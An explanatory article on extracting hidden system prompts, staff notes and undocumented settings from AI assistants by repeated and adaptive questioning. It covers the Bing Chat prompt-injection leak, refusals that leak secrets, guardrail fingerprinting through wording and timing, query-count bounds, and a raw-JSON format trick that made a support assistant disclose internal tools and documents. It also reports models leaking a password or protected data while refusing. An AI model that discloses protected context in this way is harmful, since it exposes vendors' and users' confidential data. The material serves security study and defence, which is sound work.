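# Getting AI assistants to disclose hidden settings by repeated questioning

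## What an assistant keeps hidden and what questions can reach

An AI assistant is a software product that answers messages in ordinary language. It is built on a large language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text how to continue whatever text it receives. The vendor, the company that offers the assistant to the public, nearly always adds material that users do not see, such as instructions on tone and scope, descriptions of the tools the assistant may use, and internal documents for it to draw on. Much of this is dull, but the vendor would rather keep some of it private, such as a rule about which requests to refuse or an undocumented setting. An undocumented setting is a configuration detail of the assistant, or of the product it supports, that the vendor has not published.

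Chatbot users have been getting hidden settings out of assistants for years, mostly by asking for them. Getting information out of a system by asking it questions and reading its replies is called elicitation. It requires only black-box access, which means the user can send messages and read replies but can't see the code, the internal state or the weights (the numbers a model acquires in training). Whether elicitation can work at all depends first on where the hidden detail is stored.

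### The parts of an assistant

The same model can serve thousands of different products. A company makes it into its own assistant mostly by adding text, starting with the system prompt, the vendor's or developer's instructions placed before the user's first message. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, divides these instructions into system messages, which OpenAI writes, and developer messages, which come from the firm building a product on OpenAI's models. That firm, like its users, may not know what OpenAI's messages contain, or even that they exist.

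A system prompt can run to several thousand words. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a plain request to obtain the prompt behind Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which then ran on Claude Opus 4.5. The prompt was 6,973 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). The researchers also obtained the prompts of the helper agents that Claude Code uses for some jobs. One prompt prohibited the helper that explores a user's files from creating, changing or deleting any of them. Another gave the helper that runs commands detailed rules for handling version control, the system that tracks changes to code. The main agent's prompt also included a security policy that allowed it to assist with authorised security testing but required it to reject destructive techniques and denial-of-service attacks.

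Tools are programs that the assistant can call, such as a web search or a lookup in a customer database. Each has a name, a plain-language description of what it does and when to use it, and a specification of its inputs. According to Anthropic's instructions for defining tools, the company's developer interface combines these definitions with the developer's instructions into a single system prompt. The model therefore receives tool descriptions as text alongside the instructions, even if the developer thinks of them as code, and the same question can reveal the tool descriptions as well as the instructions.

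Retrieved documents are texts that a tool fetches during a conversation. The remaining part, the guardrail, is a check outside the model that blocks or rewrites inputs or outputs. Its rules are usually in separate software. Users see only its effects, such as a stock apology in place of an answer.

### What passes through the context on each turn

A model's context, or context window, is all the text it can draw on while it produces a reply. *Context windows*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, lists the system prompt, every message so far, tool results, images, documents, tool definitions and the reply in progress. Anthropic compares the context to a "working memory" and distinguishes it from the far larger body of text used in training.

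A turn typically starts when the user sends a message, which an input guardrail may check. The vendor's software adds the message to the end of the conversation so far, including the system prompt, and sends it all to the model. The model generates either a reply or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the software runs the tool, appends the result to the conversation and runs the model again, repeating this until the model generates a final answer. An output guardrail may check that answer before it appears on the screen. On the next turn, the software sends all of this again along with the user's new message. The user typically sees only the question and the final answer.

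The hidden instructions accompany every message, so a user who fails to get at them on one turn can try again on the next. The model processes the instructions and the conversation as one long sequence of text. Labels mark which messages come from the vendor and which from the user, and OpenAI trains its models to give the vendor's messages more authority. But the model needs the text of an instruction to follow it, and nothing in the mechanism prevents it from copying that text into a reply. Confidentiality therefore depends on training, and OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully behave as its specification describes.

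The contents of the context also change during a conversation. Many recent models generate reasoning before they answer. OpenAI withholds this reasoning from users, partly because it may contain content that breaks the company's policies and partly for competitive reasons. Anthropic's interface by default keeps the reasoning from earlier turns in the context on Claude Opus 4.5 and later Opus models, but strips it out on all Haiku models, the company's smaller line. A Haiku model asked on the sixth turn about its reasoning on the second therefore no longer has that reasoning in its context. ChatGPT also cuts down conversations that outgrow the model's capacity, giving priority to the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not notice.

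### A router maker's assistant

Suppose a maker of home routers runs a support assistant on its website. The system prompt contains instructions to be polite, stick to the company's products and keep internal material private. The assistant's only tool searches the company's support library, which holds the public help articles and, because somebody indexed the whole folder, some notes meant for staff. One of these notes describes a diagnostic mode that the company has never documented publicly. It explains how to switch the mode on, and that doing so displays raw connection logs and opens settings that the ordinary menus do not offer.

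A customer asks why the connection drops every evening, and the search returns two help articles and the staff note. The assistant may well answer sensibly from the articles without using the note, but unless the software removes the note, it will still be in the context when the customer asks a follow-up question.

OpenAI compares the assistant to a new help desk employee who has learned the job from a manual. The employee can use the manual to answer customers but should not hand it over. In OpenAI's example, a developer gives a shop's assistant two instructions and marks one as shareable and the other as private. The assistant may tell customers that refunds need approval from staff in a store, but it should not reveal the instruction to use empathetic language when declining a refund. The router maker's note has no such labels, and OpenAI wants its models to lean towards confidentiality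 when material is unlabelled. They may normally still tell users which tools are available, along with facts such as the model family and the date at which its training data ends. The router customer could thus properly learn that the assistant has a library to search, and so have a reason to ask what else is in it.

### Where hidden details sit

The router case has hidden details in several places, and the prospects for a questioner differ from one to the next.

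| Where the detail sits | In the router case | What questions can do |
|---|---|---|
| In the context | The system prompt; the staff note once the search has returned it | The assistant can disclose it in words |
| Within reach of a tool | The staff note before any search has returned it | Disclosure becomes possible if a question triggers the right search |
| Learned in training | Owners' forum posts about an older router | The assistant can disclose it, with more room for error |
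| Only in outside code or servers | The router's internal software; the guardrail's list of blocked terms | The user or the model can infer it from clues, or guess |

Details in the context are the easiest to reach because the model can copy their exact wording. Details from training are less dependable, since a model retains most of what it learned as a general impression rather than as text. *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* (Willison, 2025) describes an exception from late 2025. A user, Richard Weiss, was extracting the system prompt of the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 when he kept getting a section that looked out of place. He regenerated the reply ten times, and the only variation was one missing parenthesis. The full text, about 14,000 tokens on the character and values that Anthropic wanted the model to have, was not in the system prompt. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that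 it was based on a real document and that the company had trained Claude on it. She described most of the extracted versions as "pretty faithful" to the original, though not always completely accurate.

Anthropic published the full document the following month, and it was much longer than the text Weiss had recovered. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, puts it at over 35,000 tokens, more than ten times the length of the system prompt that the company had published for the same model. The difference between the recovered and published texts doesn't show how much the model had lost, because Anthropic was still revising the document when the extracts appeared. The episode is good evidence that a model can retain long passages from training nearly intact. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary training material, because Anthropic had deliberately trained this text into the model.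 Weiss had also set out to read a system prompt and got training text instead, which illustrates the practical difficulty that a disclosed passage doesn't show which of the two it came from.

Other settings are applied by outside code. A common example is the sampling temperature, a number that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word. The vendor's software applies it while the model runs, and unless someone also writes the number into the prompt, the model has no text from which to report it. Whether the prompt includes a given piece of information can depend on the product. For Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's interface inserts the size of the context window into the system prompt of every request and adds a running count of the remaining space after each tool call. It inserts neither for Claude Opus 4.7 and later Opus models, or for Claude Fable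 5, although these models also have a limit. If asked how much room is left, Haiku 4.5 can repeat a figure, whereas Opus 4.7 would have to estimate unless the developer had supplied a budget. Anthropic documents all of this openly, but the same distinction would apply to a secret setting.

Questioning can make the router maker's assistant disclose what is in its notes, but not a second diagnostic mode that exists only in the router's internal software. The customer might still infer something from clues, though the inference can be wrong. A note headed "diagnostic mode 2" suggests that there is, or once was, a mode 1. If replies disappear whenever a certain word comes up, the customer may suspect that the word is on a blocked list. The assistant may also confabulate, which means making up a fluent statement, such as a confident description of a mode 1 that does not exist.

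Questioning can reveal a hidden detail if the detail is in the model's context or was part of its training, or if a tool can fetch it. Otherwise, questioning can provide at most a clue.

### The Bing Chat disclosure of February 2023

The case that made hidden prompts widely known involved text in the context. On 7 February 2023, Microsoft presented its new Bing search engine, which had a chat feature running on an OpenAI model. A day later, Kevin Liu, a student at Stanford University, obtained the chat feature's system prompt. According to Ars Technica's *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack* (2023), he used prompt injection, which is input that the model treats as new instructions overriding the old ones. The prompt gave the chat feature the codename Sydney and included a rule against disclosing that name. Another line, which Willison quotes, directed it to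 decline requests for its rules because they were "confidential and permanent".

At that point there was no way to tell whether the model had invented the list. On the Thursday another student, Marvin von Hagen, obtained it by a different method, posing as a developer at OpenAI. Jeffrey (2023) reports in *Microsoft's Bing chatbot AI is susceptible to several types of "prompt injection" attacks* that his version matched Liu's word for word. Von Hagen's request already contained the codename, so its reappearance proves little, but a long list of rules is unlikely to match by chance. On 14 February a Microsoft spokesperson confirmed that the prompt was genuine. By then Liu's original wording had stopped working, and he had found another method.

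The codename Sydney was not well hidden. Fortune (2023) found that a user had complained about a chatbot with that name on Microsoft's own support forum in November 2022. Microsoft said the name belonged to a chat feature it had begun testing in India in late 2020.

### Two meanings of jailbreak

People often call what Liu did a jailbreak, but the word has an older meaning that matters for the router. Jailbreaking a device originally meant removing restrictions that its maker put there, typically so that the owner could install software the maker had not approved. The term became common with the iPhone. US copyright law generally prohibits breaking the digital locks on software, but it allows exemptions, which the authorities review every three years. According to the law firm Finnegan, the 2024 jailbreaking exemption covers devices including smartphones, smart TVs, voice assistant devices,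 and routers and dedicated network devices. The Software Freedom Conservancy (2024), a non-profit that had petitioned for the router exemption, announced its renewal that October.

In the newer sense, a jailbreak is an input or conversation that gets a model to do what its safety training or rules forbid. It targets the model's behaviour and need not involve the device. For example, the owner of a smart speaker can jailbreak the speaker to run other software on it without affecting the language model that answers questions. The owner can also jailbreak the model by talking to it, which leaves the speaker's locks unchanged.

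Leaked details can serve either purpose, but a given detail usually serves only one. The router maker's note would interest someone who wants to unlock a router, but it would be of little use for making the assistant misbehave. A leaked refusal rule is useful mainly for making the assistant misbehave. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, an attacker learns that a model will answer in detail once a request has an educational context, then writes requests to meet that condition.

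Elicitation does not always involve jailbreaking the model. Bing Chat had a rule against revealing its instructions, and Liu got past it. Claude Code on Opus 4.5 revealed its prompt on request, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to the lack of any explicit confidentiality requirement. The router customer may only have to ask for the staff note if the assistant has no instructions to keep such notes private. If it does, the customer has to get past the model's rules to obtain the note, and may then have to remove the router's restrictions to use it.

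## How a refusal gives information away

Suppose the router maker finds out that its assistant has been quoting the staff notes, and adds a line to the system prompt telling it to keep them private. The assistant now declines to answer when a customer asks about the diagnostic mode, but the refusal itself may reveal something. If the model wrote the refusal, it did so with the staff notes in its context, and they may have affected the wording. If a guardrail produced it instead, the customer may be able to tell that from the wording or the delay.

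A side channel is a feature of a reply that reveals something its content should have hidden. Refusals have several, some of which anyone can see on the screen, while others take dozens of measurements and some statistics to detect.

### Refusals that explain themselves

In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, tested how language models respond to requests for political criticism. It describes some refusals as very short and unexplained, and others as citing legal, policy or safety reasons.

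Explaining a refusal usually helps the user, who can then rephrase the request or look elsewhere. But it can also reveal a vendor's secret, because it is hard to say why something is off limits without saying what it is. If the router assistant replies that it can't describe the diagnostic mode because the procedure is for support staff, the customer learns that the mode exists and that staff have a procedure for it. The customer would learn neither fact if the assistant said that it only covers published features.

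A model can also reveal what kind of secret it is withholding. In the simulated conversations of *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (2026), an adversary tried to get private data out of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model sometimes replied with a masked value, Xs in groups of three, two and four, which is the format of a US Social Security number.

A 2026 experiment tested this kind of leak over longer conversations with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The system prompt held protected data, and the questioner tried to get at it by social engineering, which means manipulating someone with false claims or pressure. The models correctly identified the manipulation and refused, yet protected data leaked in 11 of 12 conversations. It got out in three ways:

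- **Direct disclosure under ambiguous authority.** The model could not settle whether the person asking was entitled to the data, and gave it out.
- **Confirmation through the explanation.** In saying why it was refusing, the model confirmed what the questioner had only guessed.
- **Cumulative mapping.** No single refusal revealed much, but together they marked out what the model was protecting.

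The models leaked more in longer conversations, but the experimenters found no sign that length alone was the cause. To test whether a model loses track of its instructions as the context fills up, they put up to 843,000 tokens into a single message, in more than 90 calls across the three models, and saw no loss of safe behaviour. They then compared two conversations of 300 turns each. The neutral one ran to 210,000 tokens and had no effect, while the persuasive one ran to only 44,000 and gradually eliminated the model's safe behaviour. The persuasion worked only when the messages formed a connected story. Scattering them at random among neutral messages had no effect, whether they made up 25%, 50% or 75% of the total.

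The controls are fairly good evidence that length is not the cause. The figure of 11 in 12 is less certain, because with so few conversations the true rate could be anywhere from about 62% to nearly 100%, even if the conversations were independent. The count also includes conversations where the model disclosed the data directly, so it does not measure how often refusals leak information.

*Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) gives a cleaner and much lower measure of that. It covers 895 adversarial trials on nine combinations of model and tools, including Claude Fable. In every trial, the protected value was already in the model's context. The value appeared in the final answer in 52 trials, or 6%. In 27 of those, the model quoted the value while refusing, and in the other 25 it simply complied. Three of the nine combinations never leaked the value.

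The results of 6% and 11 in 12 are compatible because *Subjects, Not Authors* counted a leak only when the value itself appeared in the final answer, whereas the conversation experiment also counted confirmations and hints that built up gradually. A persistent questioner also has many more chances in a long conversation than in one task. Both found the same failure, in which a model follows its instructions by refusing but discloses the secret in the refusal.

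### Comparing refusals to similar questions

A single refusal is hard to interpret because the questioner doesn't know how the assistant would have replied with nothing to hide. The questioner can learn more by changing one detail and asking again. The router customer, for example, could ask about the diagnostic mode and then about an invented "harbour mode". If the assistant says it has no information about the harbour mode but says it can't discuss the diagnostic mode, the difference suggests that the diagnostic mode is real. If it declines both in the same words, the customer learns nothing from the comparison.

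The decision to refuse can be partly random, which makes refusals harder to interpret. *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* reports that the same model in the same scenario refused firmly on one run and complied at once on another, when only the random seed differed. Two similar questions may therefore get different replies for reasons unrelated to the secret, so a careful questioner has to ask each one several times. *FORK* (2026), a system that trains defences against simulated attackers who study every refusal, applies the same caution. Its instructions for learning from a failed attempt are to describe narrowly what failed and not to treat one rejection as a general ban.

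Auditors use the same comparisons to find out what a model will not discuss. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) built a crawler that automates this, much as a search engine finds web pages by following links. The crawler uses prefilling, a feature of some developer interfaces that lets the developer write the first words of the model's reply. It starts the reply as a list of sensitive topics, and the model continues the list.

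In each cycle, the crawler takes a topic it already has, prompts the model for related ones and keeps the first ten. It then discards near-duplicates. For each new topic, it has the model write six requests for help that touch on the topic, and submits them. If the model refuses at least half, the crawler records the topic as refused and uses it to look for others. Using six requests reduces the effect of chance and improves coverage. An earlier version put each topic into a fixed question and missed refusals that depend on how a user asks, such as those triggered by incomplete requests or questions about the assistant's personal preferences.

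To test how complete such a map is, Rager and colleagues used Tulu-3-8B, an open model, because its safety training is published and covers 36 known topics. According to the paper's summary, the crawler found 31 of them within 1,000 prompts, but the breakdown by category adds up to 30, which matches the 83% in the main text. Simply asking the model to list its forbidden topics found 77% with fewer prompts, so the crawler gained very little on this model.

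The crawler revealed more on DeepSeek-R1-70B, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, where it found refusals on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party that direct questions had failed to bring out. The model also shows its reasoning, which gave the researchers a further signal. In a balanced set of 300 replies, the reasoning section was empty in 96% of refusals. However, only 60% of the replies with empty reasoning were refusals. The rest included short, harmless answers and longer ones that followed official Chinese positions.

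The crawler also led Rager and colleagues to an undocumented setting. The search company Perplexity had retrained the DeepSeek model to remove its political censorship and released the result as R1-1776-70B. The researchers crawled two versions of it, one at full precision and one quantised, with its weights stored as less precise numbers to save computing power. The quantised version refused ten groups of topics that the full-precision version answered. Perplexity's public service showed similar censorship, which suggested that it was running the quantised model, and a Perplexity engineer confirmed this. The company had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

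Anthropic's interface supported prefilling at the time, but OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's did not, so the crawler in this form could not run on those three companies' models. Its results also don't show why a model refuses. The developer may have trained the refusal in deliberately, or the model may have generalised too far from its training.

### Which layer refused

When a guardrail is present, what a refusal reveals also depends on what produced it. If the router maker's guardrail blocks a question before it reaches the model, the refusal can reveal something about the guardrail's rules but nothing about the staff note. If the model refuses, it does so with the note in its context, so the note could have influenced the refusal. A block on the model's reply reveals the most, because it suggests that the model had answered and that the answer contained something the guardrail looks for.

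A vendor can check its own records to see whether the guardrail or the model refused a prompt. In the test system in *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), the guardrail answers a blocked prompt with one fixed sentence and never passes the prompt to the model. Exact copies of that sentence are counted as the guardrail's refusals, and a separate judge counts the model's refusals among the prompts that got through. In one arrangement the guardrail made 28 refusals and the model made 34, so the guardrail accounted for 45% of the total. In another, the guardrail made 98 and the model made 1, so the guardrail accounted for 99%. Someone who saw only the totals would have attributed every refusal to the guardrail. An outsider doesn't know the fixed sentence and has to infer the source of a refusal from the system's behaviour.

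*Behind the Refusal* (Hackett and Garraghan, July 2026) describes a way to get information from refusals with only black-box access and no prior knowledge of the system. The method compares replies to harmless and malicious prompts and looks for three kinds of change. HTTP signals are changes in the technical wrapping of a reply, such as a different status code or an extra header. Lexical signals are changes in wording, especially repeated use of the same stock phrase. Timing signals include the total delay and the estimated time per token.

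Mindgard's *Behind the Refusal* (2026) summarizes research that the security company did with Lancaster University. The researchers combined nine guardrails, six styles of blocking and three models (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) into 162 systems. They sent each system 40 prompts, ten of them harmless and ten each for prompt injection, jailbreaks and toxic language. They wrote the malicious prompts to set off a guardrail without needlessly provoking the model's own refusal. They then used statistical tests to find the features that differed between the harmless and malicious sets.

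The method detected a guardrail in all 162 systems and raised no false alarms on systems without one. Simpler methods did worse. HTTP signals alone were right 67% of the time, because some styles of blocking leave those signals unchanged. A language model that judged the text of the replies was right 86% of the time, but it also reported a guardrail in 33% of the systems without one.

To tell which refusals came from a guardrail they had already detected, the researchers stored the features of known blocks as a fingerprint and tested it on 100 new prompts. The average F1 score was 98%. F1 combines the share of real blocks that the method catches with the share of flagged responses that are actually blocks, so 100% means no mistakes. The method scored 100% on five of the nine guardrails.

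These are strong results, but the conditions were favourable. Prompts that trigger the guardrail without making the model itself refuse help in learning a clean fingerprint, but someone looking for a staff note may not have such prompts. The researchers also used a programming interface, where status codes and headers are easy to read. The router customer, typing into a chat box, would have to rely mostly on the wording of the reply and the delay before it.

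*Peering Behind the Shield* (2026) tries to identify which guardrail a system uses. Its method, AP-Test, sends prompts tailored to individual guardrails and scores how well the system's reactions match each candidate. It tests separately for guardrails that check inputs and those that check outputs. AP-Test identified four open-source guardrails perfectly in several scenarios. A vendor's private guardrail would presumably be harder to identify, since outsiders couldn't tailor prompts to it in advance.

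### What the delay reveals

Hackett and Garraghan used timing only as supporting evidence. A guardrail that blocks a prompt before the model starts writing will usually answer sooner. But an unprotected model may also answer a malicious prompt quickly, because its own refusal is short, and Mindgard reports that this caused false positives.

Timing is more useful when the hidden stages take very different amounts of time. In *Exposing the Guardrails*, Villa, Mirza and Pöpper (2025) used timing to study DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3, OpenAI's text-to-image systems. Such systems can check a request at several points. A filter may check the user's words. In DALL·E 3, a language model then rewrites the request in more detail, and may refuse to do so. Another filter may check the numerical representation that the image model works from, and a last one may check the finished picture.

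The time an image generator takes to reject a request shows roughly how far the request got, even if the error message is always the same. A request that fails the first check comes back before any slow step has run, while one that fails the last check takes about as long as a success because the system has already made the picture. Villa and colleagues compared response times to work out a series of filters that OpenAI had not documented. They concluded that DALL·E 2 relied on a list of blocked terms, while in DALL·E 3 the model that rewrote prompts also acted as a filter, softening harmful requests as well as refusing them.

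They had first compared the two systems without a clock. If DALL·E 3 had simply inherited the old filter, it should have rejected everything that DALL·E 2 rejected. They gave both systems the same 84 adversarial prompts:

| | DALL·E 2 accepted | DALL·E 2 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **DALL·E 3 accepted** | 47 | 8 |
| **DALL·E 3 rejected** | 11 | 18 |

The eight prompts that only DALL·E 2 rejected are evidence that the two models do not share a filter. But DALL·E 3 might still apply the old filter after rewriting a prompt, when the offending words could be gone. To test this, the researchers took 100 of the most toxic rewritten prompts from DALL·E 3's responses and gave them to DALL·E 2, which rejected 23. Evidently, DALL·E 3 does not apply the old filter to rewritten prompts either.

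Villa and colleagues point out that the language model in DALL·E 3 can treat identical prompts differently, so some of the 11 prompts in the table that only DALL·E 3 rejected may have been rejected by chance. A fixed list of blocked terms gives the same result every time, which makes the counts of eight and 23 more convincing.

### How much one question can reveal

These signals differ greatly in strength. Information theory, the mathematics of communication, measures that strength in bits. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The mutual information between a signal and a secret is the average number of bits by which seeing the signal reduces uncertainty about the secret.

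Suppose the staff note tells support workers to start the diagnostic mode by holding the reset button for a certain number of seconds, from 1 to 16, and a customer has no reason to think any number more likely than another. The customer's uncertainty is 4 bits, because four perfect yes-or-no answers, each halving the number of candidates, would identify the number. The assistant will not reveal it. But when the customer asks whether the number is in a particular half of the remaining range, the refusal tends to be longer if the true answer is yes. Guessing yes after a longer refusal and no after a shorter one is right 90% of the time.

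Before each question, the customer has 1 bit of uncertainty about which half is correct. Afterwards, the customer still has a 10% chance of being wrong, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty (−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1). The customer therefore learns 0.53 bits from the refusal. Getting all 4 bits takes at least 4 ÷ 0.53, or 7.5 questions, so the customer needs at least about eight to be nearly certain.

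The number of questions rises steeply as the signal gets weaker:

| How often the signal is right | Bits per question | Minimum questions for 16 values |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 4 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 8 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 22 |
| 60% | 0.03 | 138 |
| 50% | 0 | No number is enough |

In the last row, the refusal is equally likely to be long or short whatever the true value is, so the 16 values would remain equally likely even if the customer asked a thousand times. Identical refusals have the same effect, which is the reasoning behind using them as a defence. For this to work, the refusals have to match in delay as well as wording, and the assistant has to refuse consistently. If it refuses wrong guesses but goes silent at the right one, the customer can work out the value from the silence.

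Eight questions is the minimum, and a simple method would need more. For example, a questioner could write the number as four binary digits, ask a yes-or-no question about each digit several times, and take the majority answer. Asking five times per digit (20 questions) gives the right number about 97% of the time, and asking seven times (28 questions) gives it about 99% of the time. The questioner could use fewer questions by stopping early on digits where the replies agree.

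The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, and in real conversations they may well not be. Earlier replies stay in the context, and a model that has refused once may keep refusing in the same style, so repeating the question adds less information than calculated. The customer also has to know that long refusals mean yes. Without known cases to check this against, the customer couldn't tell a signal from a consistent quirk of the model, such as writing more when a question contains a larger number. If it is a quirk, asking again would only make the customer more confident in the wrong answer.

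### The limits of a published bound

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, tried to turn this reasoning into a general law for attacks on language models. Their formula for the minimum number of queries is

N ≥ log₂(1/ε) ÷ I

where ε is the chance of error that the attacker will tolerate and I is the most information that any one query can yield, in bits. The attacker may choose each query in the light of earlier replies. Each reply depends only on the query, the secret and fresh randomness unrelated to anything before it. The formula has an attractive simplicity, since a vendor that knew how much its replies leaked could set a limit on queries to match.

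The formula fails for a yes-or-no setting, such as whether the diagnostic mode exists, with the same 90% signal. If the attacker accepts a 10% chance of error, the formula gives log₂(10) ÷ 0.53, which rounds up to seven questions. One question is enough, because a single signal is wrong only 10% of the time. A majority vote over five independent signals cuts the error to 0.9%, since at least three of the five have to be wrong, but the formula gives 13 questions for that level of error. With a perfect signal, one question reveals the setting, yet the number the formula gives grows without limit as ε approaches zero.

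Kaneko and Baldwin's proof contains a mistake. It starts from Fano's inequality, a standard result that the information an attacker must gather is at least the original uncertainty minus the uncertainty the tolerated error allows. For a yes-or-no setting, the original uncertainty is 1 bit, so the required amount can never exceed 1 bit. The proof shows that the leftover uncertainty is at most log₂(1/ε), but then uses that upper limit as the amount the attacker must gather. The correct calculation for an error of 0.9% gives a minimum of two questions, which is consistent with five being enough.

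Kaneko and Baldwin also derive a version for secrets with K equally likely values, and that one is sound under its assumptions:

N ≥ ((1 − ε) log₂ K − 1) ÷ I

It gives six questions for the router's 16 values and a 1% chance of error, slightly looser than the eight above. The paper simplifies this to the first formula for large K, but with a 1% error the simplification holds only for more than about 200 possible values. It is therefore acceptable for system prompt text but wrong for most on-off settings. For a yes-or-no setting, the formula works better as a rough guide to how many questions would be *enough*, on average, for an attacker who can keep drawing independent signals and stops once the evidence is clear. The paper's second theorem makes that claim, and the error in the first theorem doesn't affect it.

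Separately from the proof, Kaneko and Baldwin ran attacks on seven models: GPT-4o mini (the July 2024 version), DeepSeek-R1, three sizes of OLMo 2 and two Llama 4 models. One of the three tasks was to extract hidden system prompts, which they tried on the OLMo and Llama models. An attempt succeeded if the recovered text scored at least 0.80 on ROUGE-L, which measures how much of two texts' wording matches in order. They capped attacks at 2,000 queries and varied what the attacker could see.

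Attackers who saw only the text of the answers needed about a thousand queries to succeed. Adding logits, the numerical scores a model gives to each candidate for the next token, reduced that to about a hundred. Showing the model's full reasoning reduced it to a few dozen. These are round figures for all three tasks together, which also included jailbreaks and recovering material that a model had been trained to forget. Even so, they suggest that the router customer would need more than eight questions, because an ordinary reply probably carries much less than half a bit about what the attacker wants to know.

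The router example also differs from these experiments because the customer wants to know the value of a setting, while Kaneko and Baldwin estimated how much a reply revealed about whether the attack had succeeded. Their counts are a guide to how much extra visibility helps an attacker, but they can't be used to predict how many questions it would take to uncover a particular secret.

Within those limits, attacks that revised each query after seeing the reply needed about half as many queries when the replies revealed twice as much information. On a graph with logarithmic scales, this relationship is a line with a slope of −1, and the measured slopes for the seven models ranged from −0.97 to −1.03. Attacks that only reworded a request, without using the replies, needed far more queries and benefited little from the extra information, with slopes from −0.32 to 0.26.

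## How repeated questioning turns refusals into answers

Suppose the router customer stops reading anything into the refusals and just keeps asking about the diagnostic mode. The assistant's instructions haven't changed since it first refused, and it still has access to the staff note. Even so, it may answer on the fifth attempt or the fiftieth, because of how models produce replies and how vendors train them to refuse.

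### Why a refusal may not last

One reason is that refusals are partly random. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent thousands of prompts from public test sets to six models, then sent each refused prompt four more times, leaving out the plainly harmful ones. In 399 of about 4,500 pairs of model and prompt, or roughly 9%, the new replies included both a refusal and a reply that was not a refusal. Most refusals are therefore fairly stable, but four tries will usually miss rare lapses. A model that answers a given question 1% of the time has only a 4% chance of answering it at least once in four tries.

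Vendors also train assistants both to be helpful and to keep certain things private, and some requests make it hard to do both. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) describes an example in which Claude Opus 4.6 was working as a coding assistant with an earlier user's database password in its context. The attacker asked for help testing a program that reads database addresses. Opus 4.6 declined to share another user's credentials, but then used the real password as an example when explaining how to write special characters in such an address.

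A third cause is that refusal training relies on examples, which can't cover every form a request can take. A model may reliably refuse a plain question about its instructions but respond differently when the same question is posed as a translation exercise or a form to fill in. What the user asks for also matters. Jordan took 265 refused requests for something usable, such as instructions or code, and rewrote them as requests to explain the same topic. The models then answered 263 of them every time. The questioner gets less this way, since an explanation of what diagnostic modes are for won't include how long the router customer should hold the reset button.

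### What repetition alone can do

If each try independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 130 tries succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or 73%. A vendor that tested its assistant with ten questions and got ten refusals would therefore have learned very little about what would happen if a customer asked 130.

The average success rate per try isn't enough to predict whether persistence will succeed, because the tries may not be independent. Suppose one wording in a hundred always works and the others never do. Someone who picks a wording at random and sends it 130 times has only a 1% chance of success, because every repeat gets the same result as the first try. Someone who picks a new wording at random each time has a 73% chance, even though the average success rate is 1% per try in both cases.

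A questioner who learns from the replies can do better than one who only repeats the same request. If each try has a 1% chance of working, it takes 230 tries to reach a 90% chance of success. If the replies help the questioner find requests that work 10% of the time, reaching a 90% chance takes 22 more tries. Multi-turn probing normally combines repetition, which is sending the same request again in the hope of a different reply, with adaptation, which is using the replies to decide what to send next.

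### Quarkslab's 131st attempt

*I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026) describes more than 200 attempts the security company Quarkslab made while testing a customer's support assistant before its launch. The first 129 all asked the assistant to disclose something about itself, and all of them failed. The team slipped such questions into legitimate ones, gave the assistant a role to play, obscured the wording and faked technical traces.

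The team then stopped asking for information and demanded output in raw JSON, a notation that programs use to exchange data. The first such attempt failed, but the next one, attempt 131, produced the first leak.

The assistant eventually disclosed much of its internal structure. The team obtained the list of specialised agents behind the assistant and the component that chose between them. It also obtained the tools and the inputs the assistant had passed to them, the output of a safety classifier, and internal procedures written for support staff, but it never obtained the system prompt.

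According to El Yadini, a rule in a system prompt works on the question, not the answer. The assistant refused questions it recognised as being about itself, but a demand for a format doesn't look like such a question. The router maker's assistant could fail in the same way. If a customer asks why the connection keeps dropping and wants the answer as raw data, the assistant might return the search results themselves, including the staff note.

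The number of attempts doesn't prove that the new approach made the difference. Even if every attempt had the same 1% chance of success, 130 failures in a row would be unremarkable. The later successes are better evidence, because a lucky success would not have repeated so consistently. The team replayed promising requests in fresh sessions until they worked reliably, and a small script using the format trick was enough to collect the internal documents subject by subject.

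To protect the customer, El Yadini demonstrates the flaw on a reconstruction, an assistant for a fictional health insurer. The reconstruction runs on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini because Quarkslab doesn't know which model the customer used. El Yadini presents it as showing how the flaw works, not how often the attack succeeds. The 129 failures were counted on one real assistant whose model is unknown, and outsiders can't repeat that test.

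### Adaptation with the number of tries held fixed

Quarkslab's team changed its approach and also made many attempts, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Research on jailbreaks has the same difficulty. *MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn attacks, warns that one method may beat another because of better prompts, better decisions about what to try next, or a larger search budget.

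Jain and colleagues gave an attacking model up to 15 tries at a defending model in each of two versions of a test. Each try was a new session, so the defender had no memory of earlier ones. The attacker could see its previous requests, the replies and feedback from the scoring program in one version but not in the other. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 took both roles, on three tasks.

Attackers with a history won 13 of 36 contests, compared with none of 36 for attackers without one. Two of the 13 wins are debatable, because the task was to get faulty code approved and the attacker had supplied a repaired version. Excluding them leaves 11 wins to 0. In one of the three tasks, the coding assistant had another user's password in its context, which is very close to the case of a hidden setting. Attackers with a history won 6 of 12 contests on that task, and those without one won none of 12.

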